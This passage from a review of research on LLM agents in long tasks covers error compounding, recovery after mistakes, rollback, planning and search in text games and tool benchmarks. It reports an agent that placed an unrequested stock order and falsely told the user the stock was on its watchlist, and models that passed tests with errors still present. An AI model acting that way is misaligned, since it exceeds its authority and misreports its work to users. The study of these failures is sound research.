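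*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model (a simple baseline for comparison), not an established law. It cites software agents whose transcripts show signs of trouble before they fail, which would not happen if every step were an independent draw. It also describes Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context was.

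According to Chen and colleagues, the outcome of a long task is often either fine or disastrous, and researchers can't yet predict which it will be. This pattern can make the simple formula too pessimistic. The rates that Rahman and colleagues found for software imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong. If errors were independent, an agent would complete a run of average length, 28 steps, without an error 25% of the time. If each step instead depended on the one before, with the rates in the table, it would do so 42% of the time, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer runs. Predicting how often an agent wins a game in which any error is fatal therefore requires knowing both its average error rate and whether its errors tend to occur in the same games.

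## Recovery after a mistake

An agent can correct most mistakes in a text game, and doing so quickly avoids the run of further errors that Rahman and colleagues found after a wrong step. To recover, the agent has to notice that something went wrong, find the action that caused it, undo the effect or work around it, and continue toward the goal.

### How each part can fail

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes an ALFWorld game in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 had trouble with all four. The task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop. ALFWorld lets the player hold only one object at a time. The agent could ask to return to an earlier point in the game, and a reviewer, which was a second call to the same model, decided whether to allow it.

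The agent's second command picked up a hand towel, which was the wrong object, but the game reported success and gave no sign of a mistake. When the agent tried to clean the towel, the game replied "Nothing happens." and the agent asked to go back. The reviewer rejected the request as unnecessary, and the agent spent 12 more turns in the same position before a second request succeeded.

By then the agent had found a cloth on the countertop but could not pick it up because it was still holding the towel. The reviewer misidentified the cause, concluding that the sink could not clean things and that some objects might not be usable.

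The agent could have fixed the situation with one command, by putting the towel down. Instead, the system returned the agent to a point where it already held the towel, which the system counted as progress. The fourth return went back to the start of the game, when the agent's hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. Its notes from earlier attempts wrongly listed the cloth as something it could not take. The agent lost after 100 steps and nine returns.

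All four parts of recovery were possible in that game, but some are impossible in a dead state. If a cooking game continued after a wrong cut, a player who had sliced the only potato instead of dicing it could still notice the mistake by rereading the recipe and identify the cut as its cause. But the player could not repair the mistake or win. Cooking World ends the game at a wrong cut, so better recovery could have helped the direct agent in the PDDLEGO experiment only with its harmless mistakes.

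### Resuming after a mistake with different amounts of help

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests which part holds agents back by placing different models in the same situation just after a mistake and varying how much help they get. The agents call software functions instead of playing text games. They handle phone and banking requests from a simulated customer (the τ²-bench benchmark), carry out scripted requests in simulated applications (BFCL) or use everyday apps (AppWorld). The mistakes resemble a wrong cut in one respect, because the software usually reports success. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message confirming that roaming is on.

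The mistakes came from 4,568 real attempts by ten open models at 487 tasks. A program compared the resulting changes with each task's reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors. Dokme and colleagues selected from these using a fixed procedure that balanced kinds of error and model sizes, and reviewed the doubtful cases individually. This left 129 *checkpoints*, each containing the software's state immediately after an error and the history the agent could see.

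Before testing any model, the researchers checked whether each error could be repaired. They repaired 57 of the errors and proved from the software's code that 15 could not be repaired. Whether the other 57 could be repaired remained unknown.

Twelve models then continued from the checkpoints under four conditions, each adding to the help given in the previous one. The study scheduled 5,760 runs and used 5,748, or 1,437 per condition. A run counts as a complete recovery if the agent corrects the error, damages nothing else that it should preserve and finishes the task. On the customer-service tasks, the agent must also tell the customer about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims.

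| Condition | Help given | Errors corrected | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 28 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Notified | A sentence stating that an earlier action was a mistake | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) |
| Localized | The mistaken action and its place in the history | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Plan-assisted | What the action changed, a tested repair if one is known, and when to involve the customer | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) |

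The next table lists each model's share of errors corrected, then its share of complete recoveries, separated by a slash. The two GPT models with version numbers in their names were not tested on the AppWorld tasks, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Unaided | Notified | Localized | Plan-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
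| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% / 1% | 5% / 4% | 2% / 2% | 12% / 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 12% / 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 11% / 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 5% / 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
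| Qwen3-235B | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 2% / 0% |

### Whether noticing or repairing is the bottleneck

Most models did no better when a message told them that they had inherited a mistake and where it was. This suggests that the main difficulty is repairing the mistake, but being told about a mistake may not have the same effect as noticing it. In runs without a plan on the customer-service errors with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error 74% of the time. No other model did so in more than 6% of its runs, even when it had received the message. The other models may have disregarded the message, much as the agents in Chen and Chen's tests disregarded reports that a command had failed.

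The plan explains the repair and also describes what the mistaken action changed, whereas the localized condition only identifies the mistaken action. The increase from 33 corrections to 151 could therefore come from understanding the error, knowing how to fix it, or both. A fifth condition that explained the error without giving a repair would separate these two effects.

Models also struggle to continue after correcting an error. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 customer-service errors but never then met the customer's goal. In a smaller test on 18 BFCL checkpoints, Dokme and colleagues gave ten models the exact function calls that would correct the error. Compared with the plan, this raised corrections by 14.4 percentage points but complete recoveries by only 3.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. By the study's counts, the models fully recovered in at most about 18%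 of these attempts.

When the test software made the correction itself and added it to the history, the share of finished tasks was 44.4 percentage points higher than without help. The models could often finish the task once the mistake was corrected, but they seldom managed both the correction and the rest of the task. Perhaps a model treats a correction it has just made as the end of its work. In 20 of 180 runs, the models undid the software's correction at least once.

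By contrast, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9 errors unaided on the 38 customer-service checkpoints, 11 when given a notice, 14 when given the error's location and 16 when given a plan. Noticing and finding the error therefore seemed to account for part of its difficulty. In BFCL, only the plan helped.

Unprompted repair also seems to be recent. The models were run three times from each of 18 customer-service checkpoints with a known repair, both unaided and with a plan. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, corrected the error in none of its 54 unaided runs and in 29 of 54 with a plan. GPT-6.1-sol corrected it in 27 unaided runs and 49 with a plan. GPT-5.5 still passed the task's own test in 36 of its unaided runs, with the original error in place every time, so this failure would not show up in an ordinary success rate.

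These results probably understate what the models can do. Most runs began from another model's history, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low for several models, including GPT-6.1-sol. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning stopped earlier errors from causing new ones.

Dokme and colleagues also checked, in 30 BFCL attempts, whether a repair existed at each point after the error. Nine of the errors became impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them, 14 could still be fixed at the end of the attempt, and seven were unclear. In one of the nine, the user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no function for that, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The software can cancel an order but cannot delete it, so the order book can never match the reference again.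 By the standard of Zhai and colleagues, the error might still be compensable, since the user may be satisfied with a cancelled order.

### Returning to the wrong state

To undo a mistake, an agent often has to return to an earlier state, and it may do so imperfectly without realizing it. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Lost in Recovery*, using agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They took runs in which an agent had completed its task, chose a step as the target, and had the same model deliberately take a wrong action from there. The agent then had to return to the target.

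To judge the result, they replayed the rest of the original run from the restored state. The agent passed if those actions still completed the task and the screen matched the original. This is a sensible test of whether two states are the same, because parts of a computer's state do not appear on the screen.

Agents that carried on with the task rarely returned to the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases when it had at most two steps, and in 6% when it had at most ten. An explicit instruction to return raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the models. The low rates without the instruction do not necessarily show poor recovery, because an agent that fixes the error and continues has no reason to stop at the target, and more steps take it further past. Replaying the original actions from that later state would probably fail even though the agent is doing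 well.

The agents' mistakes after an imperfect return are more relevant to text games. One agent had to right-align some text on a slide. In the restored state, the mouse pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. Another was changing a font and scrolled as if the font menu were still open, but a terminal window now covered the screen.

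Bang and colleagues conclude that accurate recovery improves task success and weak recovery can reduce it. When they added recovery attempts during complete tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two models trained specifically for computer use. These averages come from only two runs per setting, and the changes are about the size of the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for either effect.

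A text game player can also act on the state they expect instead of the actual one, although these tasks are not text games and a stray mouse pointer has no counterpart in typed commands. For example, a player who cuts short a trip to the pantry and walks back to the kitchen may assume that everything is as before, even though they left the knife behind. The kitchen's description will not mention the missing knife, so the player has to remember where it is or check the inventory.

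### Rollback

Software can avoid imperfect returns by restoring the state exactly. In a *rollback*, a program returns the environment to an earlier state while the agent keeps what it has learned since. Yu and colleagues call their version *Rollback-Induced Reflection*, or RIR. Before each command it saves a checkpoint containing the game state *s* and the history *h*, and it keeps the agent's notes *M* separately. Going back from step *t* to an earlier step *r* then changes the three as follows:

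(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *M*) → (*s*ᵣ, *h*ᵣ, *M*⁺)

The game and the history return to their earlier versions, but the updated notes *M*⁺ remain. One language model plays the game and does all the other work, in four steps:

1. The reviewer examines the game when the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps, sooner if the previous review found signs of trouble.
2. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector picks out the part of the game that probably contains the cause. Within it, the selector chooses the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent, which preserves as much progress as possible.
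3. The model writes notes about how the game works, what the abandoned attempt achieved and under what conditions it failed. The notes should leave out claims about the present, since "I am holding the knife" may be false after the rollback.
4. The program resets the game and replays the commands up to the chosen checkpoint.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on ALFWorld with a 50-step limit and on 271 ScienceWorld tasks with a 100-step limit, allowing up to 20 rollbacks per task. The table compares RIR with a plain ReAct agent and two other methods. Reflexion restarts a lost game once, with written lessons from the first attempt. GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method, checks the game at intervals and goes back when a step looks unreliable.

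| Model | Game | ReAct | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | ALFWorld | 67.2% | 74.6% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | ScienceWorld | 31.4% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ALFWorld | 85.8% | 77.6% | 62.7% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ScienceWorld | 67.9% | 62.4% | 53.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ALFWorld | 96.3% | 97.0% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceWorld | 70.1% | 70.9% | 72.3% | 79.7% |

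RIR won the most games in every row, but rollback does not always improve results. GA-Rollback did worse than plain ReAct in four of the six rows. In ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR. An unnecessary rollback discards useful progress, so the benefit depends on noticing and diagnosing mistakes correctly.

Some of RIR's gain also comes from its reviews and notes. In ScienceWorld, Yu and colleagues ran a version that reviewed the game and wrote notes but never restored a state. It won 34.0% of games with Qwen3-14B, 70.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and 75.6% with Qwen3.8-27B. Its improvement over ReAct was between 29% and 58% of the full method's. A version with rollback but without the notes did about as well, winning 35.4%, 69.4% and 74.2%.

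The successful games that the paper prints from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld did not need a rollback either. In one, the agent put a spray bottle on the toilet instead of a soap bottle. It could still have fetched the soap bottle from the countertop and finished, because its hand was free and the spray bottle was not in the way. Yu and colleagues correctly argue that correcting the agent's notes could not have undone the mistake, but the agent did not need to undo it.

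In the other, the agent was in the bedroom and tried to pick up a battery that was in the workshop. The model attributed the failure to the command's wording, but the rollback happened to return the agent to the workshop, where the same command worked. The agent could also have gone back there with one command. In both games, rollback helped by interrupting an unproductive course of action. Since ALFWorld has no dead states, none of the gains there come from escaping one. ScienceWorld has dead states, but Yu and colleagues do not count how many rollbacks escaped one.

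### What rollback takes out of the game

In the graph of game states, allowing rollback adds an arrow from each state to every earlier state in the same attempt. Since the game is winnable at the start, it stays winnable after any action while the agent has rollbacks left. A mistake only adds the steps needed to regain the lost progress.

In a cooking game, an agent that ignored the recipe and guessed the cut and the heating for two ingredients, with three options for each guess, would win one game in 81 on average without rollback. With rollback, the program would restore the game after a wrong cut ended it, and the agent's notes would rule out that cut. The agent would make at most two wrong guesses for each of the four choices, so it would need at most eight of the 20 rollbacks allowed. It would win every time if it had enough steps, but it would still not be in the habit of checking the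 recipe before cutting.

A high score with rollback therefore shows that an agent can find a solution by trial and error, but it is weak evidence that the agent would succeed with only one attempt. RIR also starts each task with new notes, so what the agent learns from ruining one meal does not carry over to the next recipe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a checkpoint cannot retract an email the agent has already sent.

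Rollback is still useful when an agent has an accurate simulator, because the agent can make its mistakes there and then carry out the successful sequence in the real environment. This is planning, and it depends on the simulator correctly predicting which actions make the task impossible to complete.

### Learning from a lost game

Restarting gives up all progress, so it is worthwhile only if the agent plays differently the next time. In computer use, Bang and colleagues found that resuming a failed task partway through succeeded more often than starting over, especially when the agent had few attempts. In the table above, Reflexion's second attempt with written lessons helped Qwen3-14B but not DeepSeek-V3, perhaps partly because both attempts drew on the same budget.

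Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests how models learn over many more attempts with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game played mostly with cards. The player explores a wilderness, and the part of the game used in the test has 21 objectives to complete. Models play through a text interface and can keep notes from one playthrough to the next.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs, and they completed far fewer objectives than an experienced human player, who completed 20. They repeatedly made the tactical mistake of pursuing objectives while ignoring nearby threats. As a result, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert.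 The models also tried few of the possible starting decks, even though most playthroughs were only for practice. With a written strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

Newer models have made that finding partly out of date. According to Epoch AI's author page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of the strategy the benchmark is supposed to test.

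The clearest evidence of learning comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which compares two groups of runs. One group has eight practice playthroughs followed by two that count, and the other has only the two that count. The *learning score* is the best result with practice minus the best result without it. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, several leading models gained two to three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting.

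The best models can now learn something from repeated play, but slowly, gaining two or three extra objectives after eight practice games. The quality of their notes seems to be one constraint. An outside audit in July found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI does not make the agents reorganize their notes because it wants to measure whether they do so unprompted. It reports that more capable models now take better notes.

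## Planning before acting

An agent can't recover from a wrong cut that ends the game, but planning could help it avoid one. If the agent predicts what a command would lead to before issuing it, it can still choose a different one. But the plan depends on what the agent knows, and when part of the house is hidden, the agent must either explore before it plans or guess what it hasn't seen.

### How PDDLego+ works

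PDDLego+ is the system of Gong and colleagues in which the model writes both PDDL files. It appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2026, and works in rounds:

1. The model reads the latest observations and writes a domain file *D* and a problem file *P*. The problem file contains a sub-goal that the agent can reach from what it knows, such as entering an unvisited room.
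2. A solver searches for a plan. If it finds none, its error message goes back to the model, which revises the files. This is the inner loop, and it allows up to five retries.
3. The game runs the plan. If it rejects a command, the software cancels everything the plan has done so far, resets the state and sends the game's error message to the model. This is the outer loop, also with up to five retries.
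4. If the whole plan succeeds, the model updates both files with the new observations, and the next round begins.

With *M* for the model and *o*ᵢ for the observations that start round *i*, an error-free round is

plan*ᵢ* = solver(*D*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ), (*D*ᵢ₊₁, *P*ᵢ₊₁) = *M*(*o*ᵢ₊₁, *D*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)

In one Coin Collector game, OpenAI's o3-mini started in a kitchen with a closed door to the south. Its sub-goal was to go through that door, and the solver returned `open door to south` and `move south`. These actions led to a backyard with a driveway further south. The model wrongly recorded a closed door between the backyard and the driveway, so the next plan began by opening it, and the game returned "No door to open." The model then added a way to state that two places have no door between them, and the new plan, `move south`, worked. Two more plans brought the player to the coin.

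### Results

Gong and colleagues compared PDDLego+ with a direct agent that could also retry a rejected command up to five times, and with a formalizer that had no repair loops. Each percentage in the table is based on 100 games, or 20 for o4-mini.

| Game | Model | Direct agent | Formalizer without repairs | PDDLego+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | o3-mini | 52% | 49% | 86% |
| Coin Collector | o4-mini | 70% | 55% | 95% |
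| Coin Collector | DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 5% | 41% |
| Coin Collector | GPT-4.1 | 94% | 12% | 48% |
| ALFWorld | o3-mini | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| ALFWorld | o4-mini | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 19% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4.1 | 5% | 1% | 7% |

The repair loops clearly help, since PDDLego+ beat the formalizer without them in every row. Its advantage over the direct agent is less consistent. Gong and colleagues report that PDDLego+ did better in six of the eight pairs of model and game, but one of the six, o4-mini in ALFWorld, is a tie. Chance could explain three others, since two are leads of only two games in 100 and the third, o4-mini in Coin Collector, is a lead of five games in 20. Only the two leads with o3-mini are clear. With GPT-4.1, the direct agent won almost twice as many Coin Collector games as PDDLego+.

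In Coin Collector, planning seems to have helped o3-mini mainly by preventing or repairing invalid actions. As a direct agent, o3-mini lost 48 games and had 47 errors that it never corrected. With PDDLego+, it lost 14 games and left 14 errors uncorrected, 3 from the game and 11 from the solver. Losses and uncorrected errors do not match this closely for every model. GPT-4.1 as a direct agent had 21 uncorrected errors but lost only 6 games.

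PDDLego+ also worked well on larger maps. With o3-mini, it won 85–90% of games whether the house had 3 rooms or 11, while the direct agent's success rate fell gradually as rooms were added. In ALFWorld, it won 11 of 20 games that needed only basic actions, but only 1 of 20 in the hardest group, which included slicing.

These results depended on a lot of help for the model. Both games normally give vague error messages, so Gong and colleagues wrote specific ones by hand, such as "You can't slice without a knife." The model also received a list of valid actions and a detailed prompt with a template for its sub-goals. With a simpler prompt, o3-mini's success rate with PDDLego+ fell from 86% to 68% in Coin Collector and from 38% to 7% in ALFWorld. The direct agent succeeded 5% of the time in ALFWorld, so nearly all of PDDLego+'s lead there depended on the detailed prompt.

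### Errors in the files

A formalizer's mistakes are easier to trace than a direct agent's, because they are written in the files. Gong and colleagues examined 27 unresolved errors from ALFWorld games that o3-mini lost. About a third were errors of syntax or typing. Another third were wrong preconditions or effects in the domain file, such as letting the player put down an object without holding it. Most of the others were false or missing statements in the problem file:

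- *Invented facts.* The model placed a wine bottle in a cabinet although no observation had mentioned one. The solver then found a plan that failed in the game.
- *Bad goals.* The model kept the goal of finding an object that the player already held, or set a goal that no plan could reach.
- *Forgotten facts.* The model dropped a room it had already seen, because it rewrote the problem file instead of adding to it. Some agents then kept rediscovering the same area.

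PDDL-gen had the same trouble with forgotten facts in the 2024 experiment. A model that writes its plan in PDDL still has to keep track of the house, but it does so when maintaining a file rather than when choosing commands.

Some errors in the domain file are never discovered. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from Coin Collector games that o3-mini had won and reused them in new games. Only three were complete. Five didn't properly require the player to be next to a door to open it, and two left out a condition about closed doors. A missing precondition does no harm until a plan depends on it, so winning a game is weak evidence that the model has understood the game's rules.

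### Why the test leaves out lasting mistakes

Whenever the game rejected a command from PDDLego+, the software reset the state, much like a rollback, so failed plans had no lasting effects. Coin Collector and ALFWorld also have no dead states. Some ALFWorld tasks included slicing, which the player can't reverse, but the game has only one kind of cut, so the agent could not slice something it should have diced.

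The repair loops would not catch a wrong cut in Cooking World either. They start when the solver finds no plan or the game rejects a command, but the game accepts a wrong cut and then ends. Suppose the model wrote in the files that the stove grills food. The solver would find a valid plan for grilling a potato, and the player would fry the potato and lose. A solver protects against irreversible mistakes only if the files correctly describe the actions that can cause them. In the 2024 experiment, people wrote those descriptions by hand.

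### Planning with known facts or with guesses

Planning agents also differ in how far ahead they commit. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. A *conservative* agent plans only as far as it can using facts from the task description or the game. An *aggressive* agent guesses everything it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and changes the plan only when the game rejects a command. The paper tests each policy with a planner, which writes the commands itself, and with a formalizer. The conservative planner follows the ReAct pattern and is close to a direct agent, although it can issue several commands at once.

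In this version of Coin Collector, the agent was told which of nine rooms held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. A conservative agent walked into an unvisited room and looked around, while an aggressive one guessed a map and planned a route to the coin. In some runs, the aggressive agents also received *priors*, which were statistics about the maps, such as that one room lay directly east of another 86% of the time. The table averages the results for DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each of which played 100 games. A failed attempt is usually a round of planning that ends in a rejected command, though for formalizers it can also be a round that produces no usable plan.

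| Method in Coin Collector | Games won | Failed attempts per game | Model calls per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive planner with priors | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conservative formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Aggressive formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive formalizer with priors | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The two policies won about equally often, but that says little about their quality, because simple search programs without a language model also won all 100 games. The policies differed more in model calls and failures. With priors, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones, which never received priors. Without priors, they needed only 13–19% fewer calls and failed far more often. The gap in failures grew when the coin was farther away. The aggressive planner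 without priors failed 1.9 times per game when the coin was two moves away and 4.2 times when it was five or six moves away, while the conservative planner stayed below 0.1.

The savings with priors are probably the best case, because Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test maps, so the priors were exactly right. The aggressive formalizers treated likely connections as almost certain. Gemini sometimes restated a likely connection after seeing that it did not exist, and it contradicted known facts 0.79 times per game with priors, up from 0.47 without them. Inaccurate priors could therefore do considerable damage, but Huang and colleagues did not test them.

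In ALFWorld, the agents had to carry an object to another room of a five-room house. Huang and colleagues supplied no statistics for this task, so the aggressive agents relied on common sense about where things are kept.

| Method in ALFWorld | DeepSeek-Flash: won | Failed attempts | Calls | Qwen3.8-27B: won | Failed attempts | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 1.3 | 5.7 | 100% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
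| Aggressive planner | 98% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 100% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Conservative formalizer | 63% | 11.6 | 24.4 | 30% | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| Aggressive formalizer | 75% | 10.7 | 12.3 | 26% | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The planners followed the earlier pattern, but the formalizers did not. The conservative formalizers had more failed attempts than the aggressive ones and needed two to three times as many calls. With Gemini, the conservative formalizer did not have more failed attempts, but Gemini played only ten games with each method.

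A likely reason is that a conservative formalizer revises its files after every short stretch of exploration, and each revision can introduce an error. In Coin Collector, nearly all the failures of DeepSeek's conservative formalizer came from leaving the player's old location in the problem file, an error that caution about unseen rooms does not fix.

The planners also won far more ALFWorld games than the formalizers, the reverse of what Gong and colleagues found with o3-mini. These tasks were simpler than theirs, with no heating, cleaning or slicing, and the models were newer. But an agent similar to a direct agent won every game, so acting in small steps did not hurt performance here.

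### Failed attempts and actual harm

Huang and colleagues describe conservative agents as safer because they have fewer failed attempts. In their games, however, a rejected command leaves the state unchanged, so a failed attempt only uses up a model call. The number of failed attempts therefore doesn't measure harm. In a cooking game it could even be misleading, because it would include a harmless attempt to walk into a wall, which the game rejects, but not a wrong cut, which the game accepts.

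A wrong guess can also go unnoticed for a while. In 809 of 3,953 rounds in Coin Collector, an aggressive agent ended up in a different room from the one in its plan. The agent carried on, and in 805 of those rounds the game rejected a later command. The delay did no damage because the agent only walked. If the plan had included an irreversible step, the agent might have carried it out before any error appeared.

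Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are costly or irreversible, such as in automated laboratory work, but say they have not tested this advice. The advice makes sense for a cooking game, where a conservative agent would read the recipe before cutting anything, while an aggressive one might guess what it says. But caution wouldn't stop an agent from misremembering a recipe it had already read.

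A mixed policy started aggressively and turned conservative after some failed attempts. With priors, it averaged about 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls per game, between the two pure policies on both measures. In a game with irreversible steps, it might be better to switch according to the action, guessing freely about where to walk but checking the facts before cutting anything.

### Lookahead search

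In *lookahead search*, the agent considers several possible continuations before each command. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a simple form. The model picks the few commands most likely to help, a second model predicts the result of each, and a selector chooses the best one. In the earlier chopped potato example, the options might be frying it on the stove or walking west toward the barbecue. The prediction would show the agent that frying loses the game, even though it looks like progress.

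Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents need this kind of search because reasoning step by step is *greedy*. They model such an agent as one that gives each action *a* in state *s* a score *û*(*s*, *a*) and always takes the action with the highest score:

π(*s*) = argmaxₐ *û*(*s*, *a*)

Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step can provably miss an arbitrarily large reward. For any two actions with different scores, there is a game in which the higher-scoring action leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of any chosen size one step later. Beam search, which keeps several high-scoring sequences instead of one, can also fail because it may discard the right sequence before its reward appears. Looking one step further ahead solves the problem in these games.

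The proof takes any fixed way of scoring actions and constructs a game in which it fails, so no fixed scoring is safe in every game. This does not show that a language model's scores are bad in a particular game. A model that can recall the recipe can give frying a low score without any search.

The FLARE method runs 16 simulations before each command by default, each up to three steps deep. A language model scores the simulated sequences, and each action's value is the average score of the sequences that include it. The agent carries out only the best first action and then searches again, so a later search can correct an earlier misjudgment.

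Wang and colleagues mainly tested FLARE on questions whose answers the agent finds by following links in a database. They identified traps, which are first steps that score well but lead away from the answer. Greedy agents chose a trap 55.6% of the time, while FLARE did so 17.8% of the time. After a first mistake, greedy agents still reached the answer in 5.4% of cases, and FLARE did in 29.7%.

In ALFWorld, FLARE raised the success rate of a ReAct agent using GPT-4o-mini from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well, at 77.4%, without a search like FLARE's. Wang and colleagues attribute the greedy agents' failures partly to irreversible dead ends, but Cui and colleagues list ALFWorld as having no dead states. FLARE's gain there may come from wasting fewer steps.

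Lookahead also has a limited range. Wang and colleagues construct a game of *H* steps in which an agent that looks *k* steps ahead falls short of the best result by at least

*R*ₘₐₓ · ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. For 37 steps and a search three steps deep, the agent misses nine such rewards. Cooking World is easier in this respect, because a wrong cut ends the game at once and an accurate search of one step would reveal it. The same search would not reveal that the player of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* should feed a dog hours before it matters.

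### Monte Carlo planning in text games

Deeper searches can't try every continuation, so they sample. Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, combined this kind of search with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each simulated step, their system, MC-DML, picks the action that maximizes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · π(*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

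*Q* is the average reward from earlier simulations that took the action, π(*a*) is the probability that the language model gives the action, and *N* counts how often the search has visited the state or tried the action. *C* sets the weight given to exploration. The second term favors actions that the model gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation ends in a loss, the model writes a short lesson that influences its later probabilities.

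In *Zork*, for example, opening a trapdoor earns points immediately, but a player who goes down without a light dies. Taking the lantern earns nothing at first. Without the written lessons, the search valued the trapdoor at 13.0 and the lantern at 12.7, so the agent opened the trapdoor. With a lesson about bringing a light into dark places, the trapdoor's value fell to 4.4 and the lantern's rose to 14.3, so the agent took the lantern.

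The table compares MC-DML with GPT-3.5 as a direct agent in nine Jericho games. Both chose from a list of valid actions.

| Game | Direct agent | MC-DML | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 0 | 48.7 | 350 |
| Deephome | 1 | 67 | 300 |
| Ludicorp | 4 | 19.7 | 150 |
| Pentari | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Detective | 30 | 346.7 | 360 |
| Library | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| Balances | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Temple | 8 | 8 | 35 |
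| Ztuu | 0 | 23.7 | 100 |

Search improved the score in seven games. The exceptions, Balances and Temple, have the longest average gaps between rewards, at 13 and 21 steps. MC-DML looked between 10 and 30 steps ahead, so some rewards may have been out of range. Much of the improvement came from the search itself, since an older system that combined search with a trained network, but used no large language model, scored 38.2 in Zork1.

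MC-DML had a major advantage over the direct agent because it ran its simulations in the game itself and returned to a saved position after each one. It ran 50 simulations for every available action. Zork1 offers about 16 actions per step, so MC-DML ran roughly 800 simulations before each real command. The agent could die in the dark in many simulations before it took the lantern in the real game. Its scores, like those obtained with rollback, are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a single attempt.

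### Searching without a copy of the game

An agent that can't practice in the real game needs something to predict the results of its actions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a language model that does this from a description of the environment *d*, the history *h*ₜ and a proposed action *a*ₜ:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *d*, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

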